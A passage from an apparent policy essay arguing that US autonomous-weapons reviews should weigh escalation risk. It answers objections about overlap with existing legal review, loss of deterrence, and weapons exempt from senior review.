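Other officials might object that the work would duplicate what planners, commanders and military lawyers already do. CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US military, found that common fears about AI in war often overlook the larger process around the use of force, and judged the real risk to be low. But CNA measured risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and friendly fire, and did not count a rival's decision to retaliate. Much of the larger process also comes too late to change a weapon's design. Some overlap would remain, but the directive's checklists already repeat duties found elsewhere, such as legal review.

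The hardest objection to answer is that features meant to prevent escalation could make a weapon less useful as a deterrent. If a rival learns that American boats always give two warnings before they fire, it can repeatedly approach until the second warning and then withdraw. Players in RAND's game also used autonomy settings to show resolve, and a navy that could not change those settings would lose that option. The criterion should therefore require weapons to offer several settings and let commanders choose among them. A commander under pressure may still choose the most aggressive setting, but that setting would not be fixed in the weapon's design.

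A new checklist item also wouldn't cover weapons exempt from the senior review. These include defensive guns on ships and uncrewed vessels, which are among the weapons most likely to encounter a rival's forces in peacetime. The department could cover them by adding a shorter requirement to the design and testing rules, which apply to exempt weapons too. A gun in service for forty years might need only a page on how crews should use it in a standoff, while a new gun for an uncrewed boat might need a full wargame.
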